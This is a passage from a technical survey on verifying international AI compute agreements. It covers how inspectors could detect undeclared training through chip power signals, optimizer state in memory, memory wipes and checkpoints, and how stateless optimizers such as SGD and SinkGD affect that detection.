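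Kimpson also rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's random forest from their published recordings and tested it on the small model. It labelled none of the text generation as training. This partly resolves the doubt about their inference runs, though Kimpson did not test the dip rule this way. A second version of the forest, also trained on examples of disguised training, labelled all of the prompt processing as training. So a classifier that does well on its makers' recordings can fail on permitted work that differs from them.

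Three studies tested detectors on disguises that the detectors had not learned from. Gargiulo and Kulp caught at least 99% of training for three types of disguise and 48% to 88% for a fourth (at least 98% with the dip rule). Rahman and Tajdari caught between 43% and 100% across twenty types. Kimpson caught at least 99.9%.

### Which optimizers the researchers used

None of the three papers names the optimizer used in its training runs, but the chip's memory gives some clues about Gargiulo and Kulp's. They trained all the weights of every model on a single H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, 11 of the 17 models would not fit. The largest, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, has 21 billion parameters and would need 336 gigabytes.

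AdamW takes 8 bytes per parameter when every number is stored in 16 bits, and 16 of the models would fit on the chip at that size. The largest would still not fit, because it would need 168 gigabytes. Even with no room left for activations, the chip could hold at most 6.7 bytes for each of that model's parameters, so either the optimizer kept less data than AdamW usually does or some of the training data in memory was stored off the chip.

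*Gefen* (2026) describes 8-bit Adam, which stores Adam's two running averages, m and v, in one byte each per parameter, plus a shared scale for every block of 2,048 numbers. With 16-bit weights and gradients, training takes about 6 bytes per parameter, or 126 gigabytes for a model with 21 billion parameters. Plain gradient descent would need only 84 gigabytes.

The program could also have offloaded the state to the server's ordinary memory, but the timing makes this unlikely. In the runs that added up several gradients, this model took 1.06 seconds per cycle, including the update. The gradients and the new weights come to 42 gigabytes each. The connection between chip and server carries about 64 gigabytes a second in each direction, so sending the gradients out and then the weights back would take about 1.3 seconds. The program could have finished in time only by overlapping the two transfers.

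How to interpret the dip depends on which optimizer was used. If it was plain gradient descent, Gargiulo and Kulp have already recorded the update on a chip that held no optimizer state. If it was 8-bit Adam, their recordings only show updates with optimizer state present.

Memory use doesn't indicate which optimizer the other two studies used. Kimpson's small model needs less than 3 gigabytes even at 16 bytes per parameter, so any optimizer would have fitted. Rahman and Tajdari spread models of up to 70 billion parameters over as many as eight chips. Standard Adam needs 1,120 gigabytes for the largest model, and eight B200s have 1,536. They have published the code for all their workloads, so readers can check which optimizer those runs used.

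### What the signals depend on

A detector could be responding to the optimizer state, the weight update, or the backward pass. The distinction matters if an operator changes optimizers. The table gives the expected effect on each signal of replacing Adam with plain gradient descent.

| Signal | Where it comes from | With plain gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated bursts of high power | Forward and backward passes | Unchanged |
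| Low power while chips communicate | Exchange of gradients | Unchanged |
| Dip at the update | Moving data, and starting many small operations | Probably shorter, but still there |
| Rise in memory use at the start | Gradients, activations and optimizer state | Smaller |

Only the last two depend on the optimizer, and neither disappears. The adapter runs suggest that optimizer state may matter even less to the dip than the count of bytes implies. An adapter with 1% as many weights as an 8-billion-parameter model has 80 million, and Adam could update them in half a millisecond if memory bandwidth were the only limit. Yet in Gargiulo and Kulp's disguised adapter runs, the update took up about 1% of a five-second recording, or 50 milliseconds. The typical depth of the dip was 0.68, and a dip that deep in a 20-millisecond average has to last at least 14 milliseconds. Moving optimizer state can't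 account for most of that time. Software overhead is a likelier cause, because an adapter consists of many small matrices and the chip has little to do while the program starts a separate operation for each one. Plain gradient descent would have the same overhead.

Without that overhead, though, Gargiulo and Kulp's rule as written could miss a shorter update. If an update lasts 10 milliseconds and the current goes completely quiet, the 20-millisecond average falls by half, which is barely above their highest threshold. The inspector could easily fix this by averaging over a shorter time, since the probe takes thousands of samples per millisecond. A program can also change each layer's weights as soon as the backward pass produces that layer's gradient. There might then be no separate dip at the end of the step, whichever optimizer the program uses.

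The extra arithmetic of the backward pass, which Rahman and Tajdari treat as unavoidable, makes training take about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. But an inspector who measures only power doesn't know how much text a chip has processed, and an inference server that handles three times as much text may use as much energy as training. Their tests found a similar overlap in the ratio of arithmetic to data movement, which was within the training range for 101 of 286 inference set-ups on an H100. Their classifier therefore also needs patterns over time.

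Kimpson's control runs come closest to separating the update from the rest of training. In these runs the program discarded every update, so the model learned nothing, but the monitor flagged every window, just as it did when the program kept its updates. The paper doesn't explain how the program discarded them. If it calculated each update and then threw the result away, the chip would have done almost the same work as in real training, which would explain why the current looked the same. If it skipped the optimizer altogether, the forward and backward passes were enough to set off the alarm. In both cases the monitor cannot show whether a model has changed. Even the second case would not prove that the monitor can detect a backward pass, because it reacts to anything undeclared and was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work.

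Another study, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, suggests that some of these detectors learn patterns specific to one kind of training. A monitor trained only on data from the training of Llama language models also recognised the training of Qwen models, which have a similar design. It placed the training of BERT, an older type of language model, near the boundary, and the training of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, well outside it, along with inference. Training ResNet-50 also involves a backward pass and an update at every step, so the monitor was detecting something narrower than either.

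No published study appears to have changed only the optimizer and compared the signals. The existing recordings can't provide this comparison, because Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete update, and Kimpson counted a window as training only if it contained one. The experiment would need only one H200. A researcher could train an 8-billion-parameter model with AdamW, then with plain gradient descent, and then run the forward and backward passes with no update, keeping the text and batch size the same. If memory traffic causes the dip, it should be at least twice as long with AdamW as with plain gradient descent and should vanish in the third run. If software overhead causes most of it, the first two runs should look much more alike. The third run would also show whether a detector can recognise training from the backward pass alone, which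 an inspector would have to rely on if an operator hid the update.

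## Checking what a chip holds in memory

An inspector can tell from power readings that a chip is probably training, but has to check the memory to find out whether it holds optimizer state. Finding the state in one place is enough to show that it is present. To show that it is absent, the inspector has to account for everything in the chip's memory, the server's ordinary memory and the disks, any of which could hold it. Most methods for doing either are still proposals or early prototypes.

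### Reading the memory

The most direct method is to copy the contents of memory and search the copy. Adam's state is a good target because its two moment estimates, m and v, persist from the first update to the end of the run, so a complete copy made at any point in between would contain them. Gradients and activations are created and discarded within each step.

It is hard to get a complete copy of a chip's memory, because an operator whose own software makes the copy can leave things out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers having the cluster's system software do the checking. When operators load a program, they would have to declare whether it trains a model or only runs one, and where in memory the weights will be. The system software, which the operator could not alter, would then compare this declaration with the code and data. The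 inspector has to trust the chips to start only with that software, and Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough. They note that a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's security module in 2020. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) report in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that Nvidia's H100 has no tamper-proof log of its activity and that the server controlling it can reset or forge its counters.

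A separate device could copy the chip's memory. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits next to the AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could log the memory's contents and compare them with what the operator has declared. In 2024 they rated the feasibility of such devices as medium and expected development to take two to five years. Tapping the connection between a chip and its memory looks harder because, as Baker and colleagues point out, manufacturers package the two together and the connection carries terabytes per second.

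A complete copy of a chip's memory would also contain the operator's model weights, which are valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore propose analysing such data on computers that both sides help to secure, and limiting what information can leave them.

### Recognising Adam's state

Even with an accurate copy of the memory, the inspector still has to work out what each block of data is. The inspector could use the sizes and signs described earlier, and could also compare a second copy made a little later to see how each block changes.

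| Block of data | Number of entries | Signs | Difference between two copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights of a model in use | Fixed by the model | About half negative | None |
| Key-value cache | Depends on the text | Mixed | Grows, then disappears |
| First moments (m) | One per weight | Mixed | Changes at every step |
| Second moments (v) | One per weight | Never negative | Changes at every step, but can only fall slowly |
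| Encrypted data | Any | Looks random | Depends on the operator |

In Adam's formula, each new v is 0.999 times the old one plus a quantity that cannot be negative, so no entry can fall by more than 0.1% in a step. If an inspector copies v twice, 100 steps apart, every entry in the second copy must be at least 90% of its value in the first. Hardly any other array with billions of constantly changing entries would pass that test. With β₂ set to 0.95 instead of 0.999, entries can fall by 5% per step, so the two copies would have to be only a few steps apart.

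These tests work only if the inspector knows where each array begins and how the program encodes its numbers. An operator could easily disguise the arrays by shuffling the entries, storing the logarithm of v, or subtracting a constant so that many entries become negative. The training program would undo the disguise whenever it needed the numbers. Even an operator with nothing to hide might use 8-bit Adam, which stores each entry as a one-byte code that can't be converted back to a number without the scale for its block. The inspector would therefore need to see the training program's source code as well as the memory.

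An operator can make the moments unrecognizable by encrypting them, because they then look the same as any other encrypted data. This would probably slow the run only a little. The program uses m and v only once per step, and during that update the arithmetic units of an H200 are idle more than nine-tenths of the time, so they could do much of the decryption and re-encryption. An inspector would still notice a large block of random-looking data, since neither weights nor cache look random. But honest operators encrypt data too, so such a block would be a reason to demand the key, but wouldn't prove training.

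### Watching for changed weights

An inspector who cannot recognise the optimizer state could instead check whether the weights change, since they change during training but not during inference. Scher and Thiergart list this as a possible method. They rated its feasibility as medium and thought it could be ready in under three years, but they were unsure how to implement it or how reliable it would be.

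One way to detect training would be to check whether a model's weights change. A trusted device would run the weights through a hash function, which turns them into a short code, at random times. It would report only the codes, so the weights would stay secret. The code stays the same while the chip serves one fixed model, but changes if training alters even one weight. Operators also change weights for ordinary reasons, such as loading a newer model, so they would have to declare those changes in advance.

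An evader could leave an unchanged copy of the permitted model in memory for the device to hash, and train a different model in the remaining space. Training an adapter would also go undetected, because the original weights stay frozen and the new ones are stored elsewhere. The inspector would therefore still need to know what the rest of the memory contained. The main advantage of hashing the weights is that it works for any optimizer, including plain gradient descent, but for the same reason it can't show whether the memory holds optimizer state.

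### Making a chip prove what it holds

Challenge tests do not require an honest copy of the chip's memory. The inspector gives the chip data to store, later asks a question that the chip can answer quickly only if the data is still in memory, and times the reply. If the chip answers in time, the part of its memory assigned to that data cannot have held anything else when the inspector asked.

Monfared and colleagues built a memory test for the H100. They fill 60 of the chip's 80 gigabytes with random numbers, which can't be compressed. At random moments, about once a minute on average, the inspector sends a new random number. The chip has to combine it with the stored data through a long series of hashes and return the result. Each hash determines which piece of data the chip needs next, so the chip can't fetch the data in advance. It can't prepare the answer in advance either, because the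 inspector's number is new each time. If the operator has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory to make room for something else, the chip has to fetch it over a connection tens of times slower than the one to its own memory.

In 550 measurements, replies took at least 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's memory than when it was on the chip. The researchers also ran the test while the chip was serving language models. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, didn't fit beside the stored data, so some of that data spilled into the server's memory and the replies became noticeably slower. The test used almost no extra power and barely slowed the models that fitted.

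Monfared and colleagues set no threshold for passing and give no error rates. Moving all 60 gigabytes is easy to detect, but an evader might move much less. If the delay grows in proportion to the amount moved, moving one gigabyte would add only about 6 milliseconds, which network delays could hide.

They also ran the test only alongside inference. A chip that passes has at most 20 gigabytes left for other uses, enough for the weights, gradients and optimizer state of a model with 1.25 billion parameters in standard training. An evader who offloads most of the data, as Yuan and colleagues did, could train a far larger model and might well pass the test with all the optimizer state in the server's ordinary memory.

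The test burdens honest operators too, since it takes up three-quarters of the memory they would otherwise use for weights and cache. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar check in which the known data could be the weights of a declared model, which a serving chip has to hold anyway. An inspector would still have to account for the cache, which can take up most of a serving chip's memory. The inspector could verify part of the cache by recomputing it from the text of a conversation, and have the chip fill any unused space with random numbers. No one appears to have tried this on a working server.

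### Wiping everything at once

An inspector can have the operator overwrite all of a chip's memory instead of trying to identify what it holds. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, reports experiments by the engineering firm Amodo Design with this method, called proof of secure erasure. The operator fills every location with numbers that the inspector can check. The inspector then asks for the contents of random locations and gives the machine very little time to answer. If nearly all of the memory holds the right numbers, little room is left for anything else, including optimizer state.

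A full rack of AI servers has about 500 terabytes of memory and disk, and sending enough numbers to fill it over a fast network link would take two to three hours. Amodo's machines therefore compute the numbers themselves from a short seed. But a dishonest operator could then avoid storing the numbers and compute each answer on request. To prevent this, the method makes each number a hash of earlier ones, so that recomputing a missing number means redoing a long chain of hashes. Amodo allows one millisecond for a reply. The server's processor can compute about 40,900 hashes in that time, but recomputing a missing number takes at least 65,536.

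The chains make the wipe slow because most of the hashes are intermediate steps that the machine discards. Amodo calculated that its first design would take 61 hours to fill 130 gigabytes. Dividing the memory into smaller sections with shorter chains made the wipe much faster. From measurements on H200 hardware, samdorey estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes.

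Disks take much longer. Amodo's test drive was advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second, but it slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes and averaged about 160. Filling one terabyte took more than an hour and a half. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk would take over 24 hours, though writing to several drives at once might be faster. Both GB200 times are projections. The complete wipe that samdorey describes was on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. The program overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached drive.

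Some memory can never be wiped, because the wiping program has to be stored somewhere. samdorey expects less than one gigabyte to remain on a large system. At 12 bytes per parameter, that would hold Adam's state and master weights for only about 90 million parameters. Solid-state drives are a bigger gap, because they contain spare capacity that the server can't normally reach but an operator could use by reprogramming the drives. Across a full rack, this could total more than 100 terabytes, enough for the optimizer state of a model with 8 trillion parameters. Keeping the disks outside the racks would solve this problem and remove most of the delay.

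The inspector has to know how much memory the machine contains, because a hidden drive wouldn't be wiped, but doesn't have to trust the operator's chips or software. All of the system's memory also has to be full at the same moment. If the operator could wipe one server and then the next, they could keep the optimizer state by moving it between servers.

A wipe shows only that the memory was clean at one moment, so its value depends on what data enters afterwards. Cankaya's MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, treats wiping as a supplement to devices that record a data centre's network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes such devices, which would hash everything that enters or leaves a cluster so that an auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the hashes.

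Under that arrangement, an inference server could reload its declared model after each wipe. A hidden training run would have to move its latest weights and optimizer state out before the wipe and back in afterwards. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained with Adam in mixed precision, that is 840 gigabytes each way. Over a connection limited to 10 megabytes per second, which is ample for text, each transfer would take almost a day. Without optimizer state or master weights, the run would have to move 140 gigabytes each way, which would take about four hours. Regular wipes would therefore slow any run that had to preserve its progress, especially one using Adam. A 43-minute wipe every day would take 3% of an honest operator's time, while a 24-hour wipe every week would take 14%.

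### Saved checkpoints

Chips fail often in large training runs, so developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of everything they need to resume. If the run uses Adam in mixed precision, the checkpoint contains the master weights and Adam's two moments, which together take up six times as much space as the finished 16-bit model. A file of that size is therefore good evidence that someone trained the model and may have meant to continue.

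Checkpoints are also easier to recognise than the contents of memory. PyTorch's default checkpoints label each array, with Adam's two moments named "exp_avg" and "exp_avg_sq". They also record the number of steps so far, which helps an inspector estimate how much training took place, something optimizer state alone cannot show. At about six operations per weight per token, a 70-billion-parameter model with 4 million tokens per batch uses about 1.7 × 10^18 operations per step. Training would pass the 10^22 threshold in MIRI's draft agreement after about 6,000 steps and the 10^24 threshold after about 600,000. However, an operator could edit the step count, and the inspector would need other evidence for the batch size.

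Many developers would have checkpoints containing optimizer state for innocent reasons, because they trained models before the agreement began. They could register hashes of these checkpoints when it took effect, and an inspector could then ask about any checkpoint not on the list.

Finding no checkpoints would be weak evidence that no training took place. Operators can delete them, move them to another site or encrypt them, and honest developers often delete old ones to save space. An evader could also save only the weights and restart Adam with both moments at zero after each failure. The first steps after a restart would be less accurate, but the run could continue.

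### Re-running declared training

Saved optimizer state can also help an honest operator. Under an agreement that permits small training runs, operators need a way to prove they described a run accurately, and an inspector can use the saved state to repeat part of that run.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that software built into each chip should occasionally record a hash of the weights in its memory. The operator would keep a transcript of the run, with the training data, the settings and a series of checkpoints. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the operator would have to produce a transcript that explains each recorded hash. Inspectors and the operator would then check the transcript by repeating parts of the training in secure conditions to see whether they got the same weights.

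To recompute part of an Adam run, an inspector needs a checkpoint that contains m, v and the step count as well as the weights. The inspector can then use the data and settings to compute the next weights and compare them with the operator's next checkpoint.

The inspector needs to repeat only a small part of the run. If the transcript has 1,000 segments and the operator has faked 100 of them, re-running 50 chosen at random will expose at least one fake more than 99% of the time, using 5% of the original computation. But Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could join the records of two genuine runs, perhaps to make one large run look like several permitted ones. Only the segment at the join would then be false, and a random sample would probably miss it.

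Detecting such joins requires a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for abrupt jumps in the weights. An inspector can also check the optimizer state, because v can only fall slowly. If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and β₂ is 0.999, every entry of v must keep at least 37% of its value from one checkpoint to the next. Two unrelated runs would almost certainly break this rule in at least one entry, and the inspector can check it without repeating any training. At a β₂ of 0.95, v can fall much faster, so the checkpoints would have to be much closer together.

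Operators could also try to invent a transcript for training that never happened. Baker and colleagues, building on work by Choi and others, list more than a dozen checks against this. One requires that the inspector can reproduce the optimizer state, so a forger would have to invent moments that fit the weights. Another requires the run to begin from verifiably random weights, which stops an operator from presenting the continuation of a secret run as a new one. Inspectors would also have to examine the training code, because it might simply overwrite the weights with values prepared in advance. Baker and colleagues do not know which combination of checks would be enough.

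Even an honest run may not repeat exactly, because chips can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The inspector has to either remove this variation, which can slow the work, or allow for small differences. Baker and colleagues report that in some experiments by Choi and others, these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

Re-running covers only the training that an operator declares, so it must be combined with a way to account for the remaining chip-hours. The operator must also keep every checkpoint, and 1,000 checkpoints of the 70-billion-parameter model would take 840 terabytes. With plain gradient descent, the weights, data and settings would be enough to repeat a segment, and each checkpoint would be at most a third as large. An optimizer without state would therefore make declared training easier to check, but it would also remove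 one sign of hidden training.

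## Optimizers that keep no state

Several optimizers can train a language model while keeping only the weights from one update to the next. In pretraining, where a model learns from scratch to predict text, the simplest falls far behind Adam unless the batches are tiny. But it has matched AdamW in reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve models after pretraining. Newer methods rescale each gradient before using it, and have kept up with Adam in pretraining at about a billion parameters. However, their designers still ran Adam on a few layers, which leaves some state in memory.

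### Why plain gradient descent struggles

Researchers usually refer to plain gradient descent as stochastic gradient descent (SGD), because each gradient comes from a random batch of text. Many also use that name when they add momentum, which keeps state. A result for "SGD" is therefore direct evidence about stateless training only if the researchers left momentum out.

Glentis, Li and colleagues (2026) tested plain SGD, which keeps no state, in *Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design*. They pretrained a 130-million-parameter model, built like Meta's LLaMA models, on web text. With Adam, such a model reached a perplexity of about 23 after 2.6 billion tokens. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so 23 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 23 equally likely tokens.) Plain SGD never came near a reasonable level. The reported run used a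 learning rate of 0.1. Lower rates made it even slower, and higher ones made training break down.

The usual explanation is that gradients in a language model differ too much in size for a single learning rate. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss is 50x² + 0.5y². The gradient is 100x for x and y for y. At a learning rate of 0.01, a single step takes x to its best value, zero, but y shrinks by only 1% per step and needs about 230 steps to shrink by 90%. A learning rate of 0.03 would speed up y, but each step would turn x into −2x, and the loss would grow without bound. Adam's scaling would move the two weights at a similar pace.

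Rare words are one source of such differences. The last layer of a language model has separate weights for each token in the vocabulary. Common tokens appear in every batch and produce large gradients, while rare ones produce tiny gradients on average. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) found that gradient descent reduces the loss on infrequent words more slowly than on frequent ones, and that this problem is smaller with Adam. The paper reproduced the effect in image networks and simple linear models.

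Rare words can't fully explain why Adam often outperforms SGD. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the human genome, using five symbols that are about equally common, apart from the one for unread stretches. SGD still finished with a loss about 11% higher than Adam's. On images whose categories were as unequal in frequency as words, the difference was only about 3% after they modernised the network and limited the size of the gradients. Adam kept its lead when they replaced a language model's attention layers with an older design. On another image dataset, SGD beat Adam by 12%. They conclude that the gap depends on how the data, the network's design and the batch size interact.

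Zhang and colleagues used SGD with momentum, so a stateless optimizer might have done worse at the same batch sizes. One of their experiments shows which parts of a language model need Adam most. They trained a 50-million-parameter model on a billion tokens and got a final loss of 3.995 with SGD and 3.683 with Adam (perplexities of about 54 and 40). Using Adam only for the output layer closed 69% of the gap in loss. Using it only for the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, closed 33%. Using Adam for both of these layers and the small normalization layers, and SGD for the rest, brought the loss within 1% of what Adam achieved on the whole model.

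### Very small batches

Plain SGD, which has no momentum, does much better when each batch contains very little text. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) used it to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, with one 2,048-token text in each batch. The final loss was about the same as with AdamW at 512 texts per batch. This comparison favoured SGD, because the researchers tried four learning rates for it but used the published GPT-3 settings for AdamW. When they tuned the learning rate for both on a 124-million-parameter model, SGD did slightly worse.

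Smaller batches help because they allow more steps for the same amount of text. The larger model took about 4.9 million steps with SGD and 9,500 with AdamW. In the example with x and y, a learning rate of 0.01 is a problem only if there are few steps, since 500 steps shrink y by more than 99%. Marek and colleagues suggest that with large batches, the optimizer has to take bigger steps, so it overshoots in the directions where the loss is steep and needs momentum or Adam's scaling to compensate.

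Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, found a similar pattern using SGD with momentum. In one five-day run, they trained a billion-parameter model for 850,000 steps at 16 texts per batch, and SGD ended ahead of Adam. But as the batch grows, Adam makes more progress per step, up to a point, while SGD gains almost nothing, even from the first few added texts.

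Small-batch SGD is hard to use in a large run because large runs divide each batch among many chips, and a batch of one text can't be divided this way. Even on one to four chips, Marek and colleagues lost 30% to 70% of the useful computing speed at the smallest batch sizes. They recommend at least several hundred tokens per chip, which on a large cluster can mean many millions of tokens per batch.

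Smaller batches would also make the update more visible in a chip's power draw, because the update would take up a larger share of each step. For plain gradient descent on an H200, halving the batch from 4,096 tokens to 2,048 would raise that share from about 2–8% to about 4–14%.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, plain SGD seems to work without tiny batches. The model writes answers to problems, a program checks them, and the optimizer changes the weights to make successful answers more likely. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three open models this way on 35,000 maths problems, with a batch size of 256, and tested them on six sets of maths and science questions. The table gives the average scores, in percent, for two limits on answer length.

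| Model | AdamW, 3,000 tokens | SGD, 3,000 tokens | AdamW, 8,000 tokens | SGD, 8,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6 | 55.8 | 69.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.0 | 48.6 | 58.2 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.2 | 29.4 | 27.6 | 29.6 |

SGD was ahead in five of the six comparisons, but some of the margins mean little. Two of the tests have only 30 questions each, so one more correct answer on either raises the average by more than half a point. The difference was larger on programming tests, where the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 8.7 percentage points more problems at the first attempt after training with SGD than with AdamW. In a longer run of 500 steps on a mixture of puzzles, SGD finished 0.6 to 1.5 points behind. The researchers report trying five learning rates for SGD and only one for AdamW, so better tuning might improve AdamW's scores.

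Adding momentum to SGD mostly made it worse. For Qwen3-8B with the shorter limit, the average fell from 55.8 to 47.1. Mukherjee and colleagues plausibly suggest that this happens because the model learns from its own answers, which change as it learns, so old gradients soon become a poor guide. In reinforcement learning, each new gradient was unrelated to the running average of earlier ones, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning on example answers the two pointed in almost the same direction.

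Their explanation of why SGD can do without Adam's second average is weaker. They argue that dividing by √v, Adam's estimate of gradient size, should matter less because they found that √v varied 22 times less between weights than in ordinary fine-tuning. But they measured absolute variation, which would also shrink if all the gradients were smaller. In their measurements, Adam's division still gave some weights a learning rate hundreds of times higher than others.

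SGD saved 15.7 gigabytes of memory on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, more than the 13.6 gigabytes that the two moments would take up. The researchers attribute the difference to smaller buffers for communication between the four chips that shared the model. The 32-bit master weights stayed in memory.

These results are more worrying than those on small batches for an agreement that relies on optimizer state. MIRI's draft treaty would limit further training, and reinforcement learning is a common form of it. An operator could apparently do reinforcement learning without Adam's state and lose little or nothing. So far the evidence covers models with up to 8 billion parameters and fairly short runs.

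SGD also changed very few weights noticeably. In Qwen3-8B, about 0.01% of the weights moved by more than 0.00001, compared with about 9% under AdamW. Hashing all the weights would still reveal the training, but an inspector who compared 1,000 randomly chosen weights would have only about a 10% chance of finding one of these changes.

### Sign descent

Sign descent solves the problem of unequal gradients by ignoring their size. It lowers a weight by the learning rate if the gradient is positive and raises it by the same amount if the gradient is negative:

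new weight = old weight − learning rate × sign of gradient

Sign descent is Adam with both averages removed. If β₁ and β₂ are zero, m is just the current gradient and v is its square, so m ÷ √v is the gradient divided by its size, which is either 1 or −1. For the weight in the earlier Adam example, which started at 1.00 and had gradients of 4 and −2, sign descent would go down to 0.999 and then back to 1.000. Adam's first step is the same, but its second continues downwards because its average of the gradients still includes the 4.

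Kunstner and colleagues found that sign descent, like Adam, handles rare words better than gradient descent. For a simple linear model, they proved that gradient descent learns rare classes slowly and sign descent does not. But their proof treats training as a continuous process, which leaves out the noise from small random batches.

Noise is the main weakness of sign descent. Suppose a weight's gradient is −1 in nine batches out of ten and 19 in the tenth. The average is 1, so the weight should come down. Over ten batches, plain gradient descent lowers it by ten times the learning rate. Sign descent raises it nine times and lowers it once, so the weight ends up higher. The gradients for rare words can look like this, because most batches don't contain the word and push its probability down slightly, while the few that contain it push it up strongly. Adam averages the gradients before dividing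 by their size, so a single large gradient can outweigh many small ones.

Larger batches reduce gradient noise, which helps sign descent but does little for plain SGD. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis of a simplified model in which the early progress of sign descent grows with the square root of the batch size, up to a limit, while the progress of SGD depends mainly on the number of steps. But the batches that developers commonly use in small experiments aren't large enough to make sign descent competitive with Adam. Glentis and colleagues trained a 130-million-parameter model with about 131,000 tokens per batch, and it reached a perplexity of 40.4 with sign descent, compared with 23.1 with Adam.

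### Rescaling the whole gradient matrix

Most of a transformer's weights are in large matrices, and each matrix has a gradient of the same shape. Adam compares each weight's gradient with earlier gradients for that weight to determine whether it is unusually large. A stateless optimizer can instead compare it with the other gradients in the same matrix at the same step. *Gradient Multi-Normalization for Stateless and Scalable LLM Training* (Scetbon, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes two such optimizers, SWAN and SinkGD, which the team designed at Microsoft.

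SWAN changes the gradient in two stages before subtracting it from the weights. It first normalizes the rows, rescaling each one to the same length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). It then whitens the matrix, which also makes the rows perpendicular to one another. Without whitening, many rows may point in nearly the same direction, and the update would move the weights far in that direction and hardly at all in others.

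Whitening takes a lot of computation. Glentis and colleagues timed the exact method at almost two seconds for one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix on an Nvidia A40 chip. A standard approximation took 14 milliseconds, but training a billion-parameter model with it was still about 16% slower than with Adam. The approximation consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, so SWAN's update might cause a smaller drop in power than Adam's.

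SinkGD avoids this computation by normalizing the columns instead of whitening. Adjusting the columns changes the lengths of the rows, so the program alternates between rows and columns. Scetbon and colleagues use five rounds. In a matrix with two rows and two columns, each row and column should end up √2 long, or about 1.41. The table follows a gradient whose first row is 4 and 3 and whose second row is 0.2 and −0.1.

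| Stage | Row 1, column 1 | Row 1, column 2 | Row 2, column 1 | Row 2, column 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original gradient | 4 | 3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| After normalizing rows | 1.13 | 0.85 | 1.26 | −0.63 |
| After normalizing columns | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.05 | −0.85 |
| After five rounds | 0.89 | 1.10 | 1.10 | −0.89 |

The first row has a length of 5 and the second a length of about 0.22. To normalize the rows, the program multiplies the first by 1.41 ÷ 5 and the second by 1.41 ÷ 0.22. The first column then has a length of 1.70 and the second 1.06, so the program shrinks the first column and stretches the second. Later rounds make only small corrections.

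With a learning rate of 0.001, the top left weight falls by 0.00089 and the bottom right weight rises by the same amount, although their original gradients were 4 and −0.1. Sign descent would have moved all four weights by 0.001. SinkGD's steps are the same size overall but vary slightly from weight to weight. SWAN would have given almost the same result, with 0.91 and 1.09 in place of 0.89 and 1.10, because the two rows end up perpendicular in this example. In larger matrices the rows usually would not be perpendicular, and the two methods would differ more.

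Neither method carries anything over to the next step, but SinkGD's update can still be long. Its five rounds contain ten normalizations, and each has to read the whole gradient matrix at least once. At two bytes per entry, that is 20 bytes per weight, unless the matrix fits in the small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units. Reading and writing the weights adds several more bytes. Adam moves 28 bytes per weight, so the drop in power during a SinkGD update could last about as long as Adam's.

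### The results at a billion parameters

Scetbon and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 1.3 billion parameters on about 13 billion tokens and compared their perplexities. The memory column counts only weights and optimizer state, with every number stored in 16 bits.

| Optimizer | Perplexity | Memory (GB) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam, their own run | 16.44 | 7.48 |
| Adam, figure from an earlier paper | 15.56 | 7.48 |
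| SWAN | 14.42 | 2.98 |
| SinkGD | 13.51 | 2.98 |

SinkGD reached the final perplexity of the paper's Adam run in about 36% of the steps, and each step took slightly less time. The paper calls this a threefold speed-up, but part of it probably comes from a weak baseline. In another comparison, the SinkGD model reached a lower perplexity (12.97 against 14.61) than a larger, 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained with 8-bit Adam for the same number of steps, which is hard to explain unless the larger model's training went badly.

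Results from Glentis and colleagues support this suspicion. They trained a LLaMA model of the same size on 20 billion tokens and got a perplexity of 15.8 with ordinary Adam, but 13.3 with a version that periodically resets its averages and limits sudden spikes in the gradient. SinkGD still reached 13.5 on fewer tokens, which suggests that a nearly stateless optimizer can compete with a stabilized Adam at this size, though perhaps not train three times as fast. The SinkGD run took roughly 10^20 operations, a hundredth of the threshold at which MIRI's draft would require approval.

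### The layers that still use Adam

Scetbon and colleagues apply SinkGD only to the matrices inside the transformer's layers. The embedding, output and normalization layers still use Adam, so a memory copy from one of these runs would contain Adam's first and second moments for part of the model. SWAN also uses Adam for the first and last layers. Zhang and colleagues found that Adam helps most in those layers.

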